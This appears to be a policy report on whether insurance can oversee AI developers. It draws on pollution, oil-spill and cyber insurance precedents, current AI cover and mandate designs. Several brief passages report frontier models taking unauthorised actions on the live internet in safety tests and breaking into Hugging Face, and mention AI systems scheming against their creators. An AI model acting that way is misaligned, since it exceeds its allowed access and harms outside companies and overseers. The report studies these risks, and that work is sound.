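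These studies may disagree because they measure different things at different kinds of firm. Listed companies are large and visible, so they may have reasons to reduce pollution that a small factory lacks. Companies that chose to insure may also have been better managed to begin with. For ordinary firms, the evidence of moral hazard from Chen and colleagues deserves more weight because it covers more of them and depends less on which firms chose to insure.

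A study of Shenzhen helps to explain how insurance could have both effects. The city named 1,066 companies in ten industries that had to buy pollution insurance, according to the Paulson Institute's *Shenzhen Establishes Pilot for Mandatory Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance*. In *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang compared the city's electroplating and circuit board manufacturers with firms not subject to the requirement, in other industries and in a neighbouring city. The manufacturers' environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72 per cent.

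Only about half of the manufacturers bought the insurance, but violations also fell among the rest. The uninsured firms may have expected that they would eventually have to buy a policy, and that past violations would raise the premium. Insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, which Cassidy and colleagues suspect was due to moral hazard. So the prospect of a premium based on past conduct seems to have made firms more careful, and being insured seems to have undone a small part of the improvement. The improvement may not last if the uninsured firms conclude that nobody will enforce the requirement.

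### Oil spills and flat levies

Shipowners often put each tanker in a separate company, which leaves the victims of a spill with little to claim against. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and the following year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. Ships above a certain size now need a Coast Guard certificate to use American ports. To get one, the owner must prove it can pay for a spill up to a legal limit.

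Most shipowners already had liability cover from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. The clubs refused to provide the guarantees the Coast Guard wanted, because the Act lets victims sue a guarantor directly and takes away many of the defences an insurer would normally have. The clubs had accepted direct lawsuits under an international treaty, but they feared that American courts would make them pay more. Some people in the industry warned that tankers would stop coming to the United States. The Coast Guard still began enforcing the rules for tankers at the end of 1994. New specialist companies sold the guarantees, and tankers kept bringing oil. An AI insurance requirement could meet similar threats, which would not prove it unworkable. But the clubs kept providing ordinary cover, and AI developers have no comparable group of established insurers.

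The United States also has an Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress financed mainly through a tax on oil. The tax was 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and later rose to 9 cents. The fund pays for clean-up and damage when nobody can identify the spiller, or when the spiller can't pay or has reached its liability limit. Many other countries belong to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds. The shipowner and its insurer pay first, and the funds cover further losses up to a maximum. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance them in proportion to the tonnage they receive.

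These levies guarantee money for victims but do not reward precautions. At 9 cents a barrel, a refinery that imports 10 million barrels a year pays $900,000. If it spends an extra $200,000 on safer tankers and halves the risk of a spill, it still pays $900,000. The tax might reduce oil shipments slightly by making oil more expensive, but it gives the refinery no reason to choose a safer tanker. The $100 fee for fuel tanks had the same defect.

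A fund can restore some of the incentive by making the spiller repay it, but not if the spiller is bankrupt. Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, but double hulls, better navigation and stricter inspections are more likely causes than the levies. The Act required double hulls, so here too a technical rule probably achieved more than the arrangements for paying victims.

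### How close is AI to a fuel tank?

Michigan's insurers could judge a tank's risk from its age, material and walls, and set premiums accordingly. They also had plenty of claims to learn from, since the state had more than 600 leaks a year even after the switch to private insurance. The EPA had set technical standards, and nearly every owner complied with the insurance requirement.

An AI insurer would also be free to charge careless developers more, but it would have trouble identifying them. It could check whether a developer keeps proper logs, for example, but nobody yet has the claims data to estimate how much that reduces losses. Data on today's models might also soon be out of date, because models are replaced much faster than underground tanks, which stay in place for decades.

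If AI agents regularly leak customers' data or damage their files, these routine harms may eventually produce enough claims for insurers to learn which safeguards prevent them, much as they learned about tanks. Trout may be right that firms most need pressure from insurers to prevent rare catastrophes, but insurers' clearest success with pollution was against leaks that happened hundreds of times a year.

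AI also faces much less regulation. No American agency sets binding technical standards for frontier models the way the EPA did for tanks. The European Union, through its AI Office, comes closer to setting such standards. The incident reports that California and New York require could still give insurers some of the information they need.

The Texas bonds mostly affected small firms, and frontier developers are not small. For a loss of $100 million, a company with Anthropic's $131 billion resembles the largest drillers, whose compliance with water rules hardly changed when the law took effect, but for a loss of $1 trillion, it is more like a small driller that would go bankrupt. Requiring $20 billion of cover, which Trout estimates is the most available commercially, would not keep such a company out of the market. The requirement would be a serious obstacle mainly for smaller developers,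 even if their models were safer.

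## Did cyber insurance make firms more secure?

Cyber insurance, which covers firms against attacks on their computers, is a closer precedent for AI than pollution insurance because hackers can change their methods within months. Steel tanks rust in much the same way from one decade to the next, so a pollution insurer can learn from old leaks. Cyber insurance is also the precedent sceptics rely on most. Insurers have sold it since the early 2000s, and for most of that time there was little sign that it made firms more secure. They began asking more of their clients after heavy losses around 2020.

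### The hopes of 2012

In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. People who learned of a theft could sue, so companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs, more than the $990,000 it spent detecting and investigating the breach. Insurers later extended cover to other attacks, including ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, according to *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026).

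In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped insurers would improve computer security as they had improved fire safety, by rewarding building owners who fitted sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and offer discounts to clients that adopted them. They could also update their terms every year, whereas a new regulation could take many years. Advocates of insurance for AI now make much the same argument.

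Insurers mostly changed what firms did after an attack, by paying for lawyers and technical investigators. According to Woods and Böhme's *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, insurers did little beforehand because there was too much insurance on offer and nobody knew which security spending reduced risk.

### Prices without inspections

Most cyber insurers assessed clients with long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. An intruder needs only one such account. A technical test might have found these accounts, but brokers and clients disliked intrusive assessments, and an insurer that insisted on one could lose the customer to a competitor.

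Most insurers learned so little from the questionnaires that they based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. A firm that spent more on security could therefore expect little or no discount.

Insurers also had little evidence about which security measures deserved a discount. The law made firms report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, and victims often kept quiet to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. Even good records went out of date as attackers adapted to new defences. Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers that had not expected the increase doubled or tripled many clients' premiums (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

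An attack exploiting a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit most of an insurer's clients at once, whereas a hurricane damages one region. Many insurers therefore excluded attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure, and limited how much cover they sold. This kept them solvent but left them with little to gain from preventing the worst attacks.

### The missing reports

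Insurers could still have learned from their own clients' breaches, since they were often paying for the investigations, but lawyers usually prevented this. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Breached firms routinely put a lawyer in charge of the response, and the lawyer hires the investigators. Firms do this partly to keep the findings secret, because opponents in a lawsuit often can't obtain material prepared for a lawyer.

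In 2020 a court refused to protect the investigators' report on a breach at the bank Capital One from disclosure. Many lawyers responded by preventing such reports from being written. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged a written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

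Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators recommend nine fixes and the client makes only three, the victim of a later attack can use the list as evidence of negligence. But without a list, the client's technical staff may forget the advice or fail to get the money to act on it. One investigator pointed out that a client can't block 7,000 internet addresses without having them in writing. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that lawyers also often slowed the response to an attack by adding contractual and communication steps.

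Insurers almost never saw written findings. They got phone calls instead, and several insurers complained that the information was inaccurate or too vague to use. One underwriter rebuilt the company's approach to ransomware after the losses of 2020, but admitted that the new version was "not from real data".

Insurers accept this because they also pay for the lawsuits. Suppose a written report would add $200,000 to the expected cost of a lawsuit, while its lessons would prevent $1 million of claims across the industry. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $100,000 in claims, so it is better off without the report.

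These interviews explain well why insurers learned so little, but they don't measure whether insured firms were more secure than similar uninsured firms. Schwarcz and Wolff's conclusion that cyber insurance did little for security is therefore an informed judgement based on how insurers behaved, and the true effect could have been somewhat better or worse.

### The argument about AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop in the same way. They assume that companies facing liability for AI will buy insurance against it. Liability would then affect safety largely through the terms that insurers set, and insurers can reward safety only if they know which companies are safe.

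They doubt that insurers will have the data to know this. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and the victim of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used AI. Any records insurers do collect may soon be out of date because the technology changes so quickly.

Insurers would also have to examine each company's systems, which Schwarcz and Wolff think is even harder than examining an ordinary computer network. Few insurers employ people who could do it, and competition would again push them towards light assessments.

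Even a thorough inspector would need to know what to look for, and experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 13 per cent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those had no access controls on their AI systems. Insurers could easily demand such controls, but we can't tell from this figure whether they prevent breaches without knowing how many of the companies that weren't breached also lacked them.

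Their last two premises are about what insurers do when they can't judge a risk. The first is that insurers will exclude or cap losses from flaws in AI models, because many businesses rely on the same few models and one flaw could cause losses for most of an insurer's clients. The second is that insurers will find it easier to reduce liability with lawyers than to reduce harm.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that AI premiums will depend on crude measures such as a company's size and industry and will do little for safety. They make an exception for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and could become frequent enough to study. For most other risks, they want laws that require companies to report incidents and test their systems. Congress didn't pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the Washington meeting, and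 Schwarcz and Wolff don't want to wait another decade for insurers to collect the data.

### After the ransomware losses

Trout argues that cyber insurers have since improved. They now agree on requiring measures such as multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an intruder). They also scan clients' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. Insurers can require a measure without knowing exactly how much it reduces losses, which avoids some of the difficulty of pricing.

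The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a less favourable account in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure to verify what clients were doing.

Trout also points to the insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. It was only 32.4 per cent in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then fell back to its earlier level. Trout blames the rise on the pandemic, when staff suddenly worked from home and criminals took advantage. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if ransomware claims were already climbing in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff report.

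The later fall in the loss ratio does not show that the new requirements worked either, because higher prices also lower the ratio. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $70 million in claims has a loss ratio of 70 per cent. If it doubles its prices and the attacks continue as before, the ratio drops to 35 per cent. Trout accepts that exclusions have helped to keep cyber insurance profitable, and that good overall results are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual clients.

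A comparison of claims from similar firms with and without the required measures would be better evidence. Economists made this kind of comparison for fuel tank leaks in Michigan and Illinois, but Trout doesn't make one for cyber insurance. Multi-factor authentication plausibly prevented some attacks, but we can't tell how many from the loss ratios.

### AI-driven attacks in 2026

The rating agency Moody's found that cyber insurance premiums were falling while AI-driven attacks accelerated (Recamara 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*). Better security may have reduced claims, or insurers may have been cutting prices to win customers. The second explanation would fit Schwarcz and Wolff's account. In November the cyber insurer Coalition warned that AI attacks could push up both claims and premiums, with email scams and payment fraud becoming more frequent (Underhill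 2026, *Coalition*).

The measures that insurers adopted after 2020 may not work well against these attacks. *Viewpoint* (Woods, 2026), an article on how AI is changing cybercrime, describes an employee joining a video call with what appears to be the chief executive of the parent company. Multi-factor authentication, which can keep intruders out of the employee's account, can't stop the employee from following an impostor's instructions.

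Insurers are also rewriting policies because AI agents raise new questions about what counts as a hack (Rooprai and Saini, August 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). The head of cyber insurance at HSB, a company that began by inspecting boilers, argued for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber cover, which would at least leave the claims in one place (Snape, 2026, *You can’t really separate them*).

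The insurer Allianz found that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but AI isn't in the top 20 in claims data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that many AI losses are claimed under cyber, directors' or product liability insurance, and that most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's premise about poor data.

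### Would a few large clients make a difference?

Trout's main reply is that most cyber policies are small or exclude catastrophes, whereas the few frontier developers would each need a large policy.

A typical cyber premium is between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent of the policy limit. Even at the top rate, a $5 million policy brings in only $25,000 a year, which won't pay for much expert testing. A $500 million policy at the same rate brings in $2.5 million. Trout notes that the few insurers writing large cyber policies do invest in sophisticated modelling and loss prevention. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that insurers asked for investigators' reports on claims worth millions but not on smaller ones. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that insurers investigate more closely when more money is at stake.

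Insurers' reliance on questionnaires is therefore the part of the cyber record they are least likely to repeat with frontier developers, though they could easily repeat it with the thousands of ordinary businesses that use those developers' models.

Having few clients makes the shortage of data worse, however. Cyber insurers struggled to learn which measures worked even with thousands of clients. An insurer covering five developers would have almost no claims to compare, so it would have to rely on testing and on models of how accidents might happen. A larger premium would pay for more inspectors, but they would still lack data on which safeguards prevent a catastrophe. Competition could also be fiercer, because an insurer that lost one of five equal clients would lose a fifth of its business.

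Trout expects AI insurers to have less trouble than cyber insurers with adversaries who adapt, unless AI systems scheme against their creators. The Hugging Face breach makes this less reassuring, because OpenAI's models behaved much as a human attacker would. Criminals who misuse models will also adapt.

Lawyers would pose almost the same problem for AI insurance, at least where victims have to prove negligence. A developer's records of failed safety tests would be as useful to a plaintiff as a report on a data breach. An insurer with a large policy to offer could demand the records as a condition of cover. At least one cyber insurer has drafted such a term, and a foreign insurer obtained a report by refusing to pay without it. But clients would still worry that plaintiffs could get the same documents. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the investigation confidential while requiring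 firms to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack. A similar rule for AI incidents would give insurers evidence to learn from without punishing developers for investigating thoroughly.

Exclusions are the part of cyber insurance's record that Trout would find hardest to answer. A large policy gives an insurer reason to study catastrophes only if the policy covers them, and Trout expects insurers to exclude AI catastrophes unless the law stops them. Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction therefore looks right for any cover that developers buy voluntarily, while Trout's more hopeful prediction depends on a legal requirement that doesn't yet exist.

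## Which AI risks do insurers cover today, and how do they price them?

At the end of 2026, most American businesses that use AI have some insurance for its risks, often only because their policies don't mention AI. The companies that build frontier models have very little insurance for what they could owe.

### Businesses that use AI

A typical business has a general liability policy for injuries and property damage, and perhaps a professional policy for mistakes in its paid work. Insurers wrote most of these before generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) became common. The policies contain no wording about it, so they generally cover it. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*.

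A business needs this cover because its AI supplier accepts little of the risk. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to what the customer paid it over the previous 12 months. A firm that spends $50,000 a year on a model and loses $5 million because of it can recover at most 1 per cent of its loss. As an exception, OpenAI and its main competitors promise to cover intellectual property claims.

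Insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the wording that most American general liability insurers start from, introduced optional AI exclusions in January 2026. Its form CG4047 removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, including defamation and similar harms. If a manufacturer uses a chatbot to help write a heater's manual and the heater burns down a house, the insurer could argue that the fire arose out of generative AI.

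The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed an even broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could then lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh makes its money arranging insurance, but Doyle's warning clearly applies to Berkley's wording.

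More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their cover, and by April 2026 regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Not all of these groups will use the exclusions; AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, and no replacement cover on sale from insurers whose policies state regulators approve. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through professional policies too, and that most brokers' clients had not checked their cover.

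The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, because most kinds of policy never covered most kinds of loss. Employment insurance, for example, doesn't pay for a patent dispute, whether or not AI caused it. A business can usually still insure against injuries from faulty AI, data breaches, and discrimination by AI hiring tools, each under a different policy, but some AI risks aren't covered by any of the eight.

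### What specialist insurers check

Several insurers sell policies specifically for AI, and they check their clients in different ways. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the client and pays if the system does worse. It insures a mortgage-screening tool, for example, that it evaluated itself. This works well for tools that perform the same task many times. If an insurer tests such a tool on 10,000 old applications and the tool misjudges 200, the insurer has a good estimate of the error rate (2%) before anyone makes a claim.

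The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, requires clients to be certified under AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard for AI agents, and offers them up to $50 million of cover. One client is ElevenLabs, which makes AI-generated voices. Outside evaluators test clients' agents every quarter, which is a much more serious check than a form but isn't live monitoring. If a client replaces the underlying model the day after a test, its agents could run on the new model for almost three months before the next test.

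Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, asks clients a set of questions about how they govern their AI. Cyber insurers learned little from questionnaires, and clients can just as easily give true but misleading answers about AI.

Other policies mainly cover particular kinds of failure or lawsuit. Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis, offers up to $25 million in cover for inaccurate output, poor performance and breaches of regulation. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 to medium and large firms that use generative AI. Its policies, like the later pollution policies, cover only claims that arise while the policy is running. By Testudo's count, the total number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025.

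AXA XL covers companies that build or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. A company with its own model can show an insurer its training data and test results, but a small business using ChatGPT, the more common kind of customer, has nothing comparable.

### How serious is the retreat?

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued in September 2026 that insurers had become the most important regulators of AI use in America, but were "regulating by withdrawal". Insurers covered earlier technologies on conditions that gradually became the usual safety practices. But most have moved to refuse cover for AI without telling clients how they could get it.

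CSIS explains this with a nine-part test of insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association applied the test to generative AI, which failed three parts and had difficulty with five. The most basic failure, according to CSIS, is that an insurer can't see which models a client uses or whether its safeguards exist. The second is the size of the largest possible loss, because so many clients share the same few models. CSIS describes the third inconsistently, as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another.

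The evidence on the size of losses is also weak. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and attributes them all to systems that confidently produce false content. But the settlement was about pirated books, and another listed loss, $25 million at the engineering firm Arup, came from a fraud that used fake video of its executives. Insurers would normally cover these losses under different policies and price them separately.

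CSIS worries mostly that insurers' retreat will slow the adoption of AI, because a business often can't do something without insurance. Most large ports, for example, won't admit oil tankers without cover, but frontier developers keep releasing models with very little insurance. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, common guidance for state regulators on exclusions, a public backstop, and licensed private verifiers. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these verifiers, paid for the research.

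Abraham and Sharkey think fears about AI's insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about businesses that use AI. But cyber insurers built a large business over years without checking their clients' security much, so widely available AI cover would not necessarily bring close scrutiny.

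### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. The amount may have changed since. CSIS gives no comparable figure for Anthropic. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company has told investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents.

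In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion plus interest for downloading millions of pirated books (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, 2025). CSIS says the money comes from Anthropic's own balance sheet. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance "didn't fully pay", so insurers may have contributed something.

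This settlement is weak evidence of how insurers would treat a cyberattack or an injury, because policies often exclude intellectual property disputes, as Abrams (2025), the head of claims at an insurer, points out. A Delaware ruling from February 2026 is more worrying for developers. The judge decided that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media platforms were addictive. The families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT also blame the product's design, so OpenAI's insurers may try a similar argument.

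Insurers have enough money to offer much more cover. A large company can buy billions of dollars of property cover, and Trout estimates that commercial insurance could provide at most $20 billion, 67 times OpenAI's reported cover. But Aon's Kevin Kalinich says insurers aren't yet willing to commit enough capital to cover frontier developers. They fear that a single mistake by a developer could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once, leading to claims from both the developer and its customers, whom the same insurers may also cover.

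Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 share filing, the S-1, that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also thought insurers might lack the necessary expertise.

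This warning is believable, even though companies list all sorts of dangers in these documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. A trillion-dollar loss would be 50 times Trout's estimate of what insurers could cover. Insurers' lack of expertise may limit oversight more than their lack of money. Higher premiums could attract more capital fairly quickly, but an insurer that doesn't understand a model can't tell its developer what to fix.

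OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can set money aside for claims, but any inspectors it employed would ultimately work for the developer. It would bring in outside scrutiny only if it bought reinsurance and the reinsurer insisted on checking the developer.

### Setting a price without past claims

An insurer with no claims to learn from can imagine how an accident would happen and estimate the chance of each step, as engineers do for reactor meltdowns.

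Suppose an insurer wants to cover a developer against break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. If the developer does 100 similar runs a year, the insurer can expect unauthorised action in about eight of them.

The other numbers in this example are guesses. It assumes that 1 in 100 of these actions leads to a break-in at another company, and that 1 in 50 break-ins costs $100 million while the rest cost almost nothing. The chance of a $100 million loss is then 0.16 per cent a year (8 × 0.01 × 0.02), and the average cost is $160,000 a year. An alarm that stopped half the break-ins would save the insurer $80,000 a year, so it could offer a discount for the alarm before it had paid any claims.

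The result is only as reliable as the worst guess behind it. If 1 in 5 break-ins, rather than 1 in 50, costs $100 million, the average cost is $1.6 million. A model that can get past one barrier is probably more likely to get past the next, so an insurer that treats the barriers as independent will charge too little.

An insurer that can't choose between the two estimates can add a loading for ambiguity, an extra charge for not knowing the odds. If it thought the estimates equally likely, the average cost would be $880,000, but a cautious insurer might charge $1.6 million, a loading of $720,000. Covering more developers would not remove the need for the loading, because an estimate that is wrong for one developer is probably wrong for all of them.

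A loading makes insurance expensive even for careful developers, but it gives them a reason to grant the insurer access. A developer that could prove the lower estimate was right would save most of the $1.6 million. Proving it is harder with the most dangerous models. The broker Gallagher Re found in June 2026 that insurers couldn't properly evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access to some of them and the public tests have become too easy. Insurers therefore have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

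An insurer's simplest protection is to start with low limits. With a limit of $25 million, the same policy would cost the insurer an average of $40,000 a year on the low estimate and $400,000 on the high one, so a wrong guess would cost it at most $360,000 a year on average, instead of $1.44 million. This is probably one reason specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million. Low limits still don't protect an insurer against one fault that affects many clients. If it sold 20 policies of $25 million each to firms that all used the same model, it could owe $500 million at once.

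### Known dangers and surprises

Trout looked at four kinds of rare disaster that insurers have priced (nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics) and concluded that insurers do fairly well with dangers they have recognised, even when they can't measure them, but very badly with dangers they haven't thought of.

Nuclear power is Trout's best example of a recognised danger. A 1981 study found that insurers' premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government-commissioned estimate was one in 20,000 years. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed actual events in 1992, the insurers' figure proved closer.

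This is impressive, but a premium isn't a direct measure of how likely an insurer thinks an accident is. The insurers may have thought accidents were much rarer than one in 400 years and added a large loading to the premium because they weren't sure. That would have been sensible, but it would show caution rather than skill at estimating the risk.

Cyber insurers also knew that a catastrophe was possible and mostly stayed profitable. Even the worst-hit insurers rarely paid out more than about $1.30 in claims for each dollar of premiums in a year. Trout acknowledges, however, that both cyber and nuclear insurers limited what they could owe. Their record therefore shows only that they could price a catastrophe's losses up to those limits.

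Terrorism insurance went much worse. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

Insurers had plenty of warning about terrorism, though Trout treats it as a danger they hadn't thought of. Earlier attacks had caused hundreds of millions of dollars of damage without much reaction from American insurers. In Britain, IRA bombings had driven reinsurers out of the market for terrorism cover by 1993. American insurers seem to have known about the risk and ignored it, which is less excusable than not having thought of it, and they could make the same mistake with AI. An ordinary policy that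 covers AI without mentioning it is much like a policy from 2000 that covered terrorism for free. A July 2026 report that AIUC wrote with other insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in cover of this kind, which nobody had priced.

Life insurers coped fairly well with Covid-19. They had planned for pandemics, partly because regulators made them hold capital for one. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. Trout counts cyber insurers' losses in 2020 and 2021 as another such surprise.

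Insurers have recognised the most obvious AI dangers, but so far they have mostly responded by excluding them from cover. ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents 11 days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Unexpected claims may come under policies that seem to have little to do with AI. For example, if a model fault stopped hospitals, banks and warehouses on the same day, insurers that cover lost income could face the same problem as in 2020.

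### Scrutiny without a mandate

Frontier developers get very little scrutiny from this market. CSIS describes several insurers that check how businesses use AI, but none that inspects a frontier developer. Munich Re's method requires a task with a measurable error rate, and insurers can't measure the rate of catastrophes by running 10,000 trials. AIUC's quarterly tests are the most promising approach, but they are for AI agents, and a developer can also cause harm through models it uses only internally.

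Premiums would not pay for much inspection. At the top rate for cyber insurance, 0.5 per cent of the limit, a $300 million policy brings in $1.5 million a year. Claims usually take 40 to 60 per cent of premiums, which would leave $600,000 to $900,000 for inspectors, brokers, administration and profit. Insurers may charge more for AI, but even at ten times that rate they would have less than $10 million a year left after claims.

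A developer could let an insurer inspect its models more closely in return for more cover or a lower price, but the largest developers have little to gain from this. Anthropic, for example, could easily pay a $300 million claim itself.

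## How would an insurance mandate be designed, and how much monitoring would it pay for?

Because the largest developers have little to gain from an insurer's inspection, advocates of oversight by insurance want the law to require developers to buy much more cover than they do today. At the prices insurers have quoted, five frontier developers with $2 billion of cover each would together pay $600 million to $1 billion a year. A tenth of that could employ 60 to 100 inspection specialists. However, insurers may refuse to sell so much cover.

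### Why developers would not insure enough by choice

Weil expects developers to leave the largest risks uninsured because they could never pay such judgments anyway. Trout thinks other factors matter too, and guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. If that is right, a developer's caution depends less on what it could pay than on how it sees the risk and what its rivals are doing.

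Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $2 billion loss, so fair cover would cost each of them $20 million a year. Four estimate the chance correctly. The fifth puts it at 0.1 per cent, thinks the cover is worth only $2 million, and doesn't buy it. It also sees less reason to delay a release, so it may well overtake the others. Trout argued in 2024 that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger, an example of what economists call the winner's curse. A mandate would require the fifth developer to buy cover too.

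Competition discourages the other four too. Part of a premium may pay for safety research that helps every developer, so a company that buys cover when its rivals don't is subsidising them. And if insurers charge everyone the same because they can't tell who is careful, the careful developers are the most likely to drop out, which leaves insurers with the worst risks and pushes up the price. A mandate keeps careful developers insured, and insurers need not worry that a client they have made safer will stop buying insurance.

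### A broad mandate at $100 million

Trout compares two ways to write the law. The less promising one would make many developers, and the businesses that use their models, insure against many kinds of harm. It would require a coverage limit of about $100 million, let insurers add exclusions, and accept almost any insurer, including a captive.

Developers would easily find this cover, because several insurers that specialise in unusual risks would probably compete to sell it. Uncertainty about the odds would push prices up, while competition for customers and claims data would push them down. With limits this low, insurers could wait to see what claims arrive, so none would spend much on studying the risk in advance. Policies that cover technology companies' mistakes typically cost between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the limit. At those rates, a $100 million policy would bring in $300,000 to $3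 million a year. If a tenth of that went to inspection, the inspection budget would be $30,000 to $300,000 a year.

Insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes such as biological attacks or power grid failures. Even if the law forbade those exclusions, catastrophic risks would be a small part of what the policy covered. An insurance insider told Trout that an insurer might at best set up a working group on catastrophic risks, and at worst would assign them to someone who was already busy.

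The largest developers would avoid outside insurers by using captives, which are insurers they own, as big companies often do to meet insurance requirements. Suppose Google paid its captive $10 million for a policy. The money would stay within the company unless something went wrong, in which case Google would in effect pay the claim itself. No outsider would have inspected its models in either case.

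Trout expects a broad mandate to do little, if anything, for safety, though it would make coverage clearer to businesses as insurers moved AI risks into separate policies. This may be too pessimistic about routine harms. Leaks from Michigan's filling stations fell even though the stations needed only $1 million of cover, but insurers can assess a fuel tank much more easily than a chatbot.

### A narrow mandate at $2 billion

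Trout's preferred law would apply only to the few frontier developers, and only for catastrophes it named. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover, nearly seven times what OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. Insurers could not exclude critical infrastructure failures; chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harms; or large-scale failures caused by the spread of AI agents.

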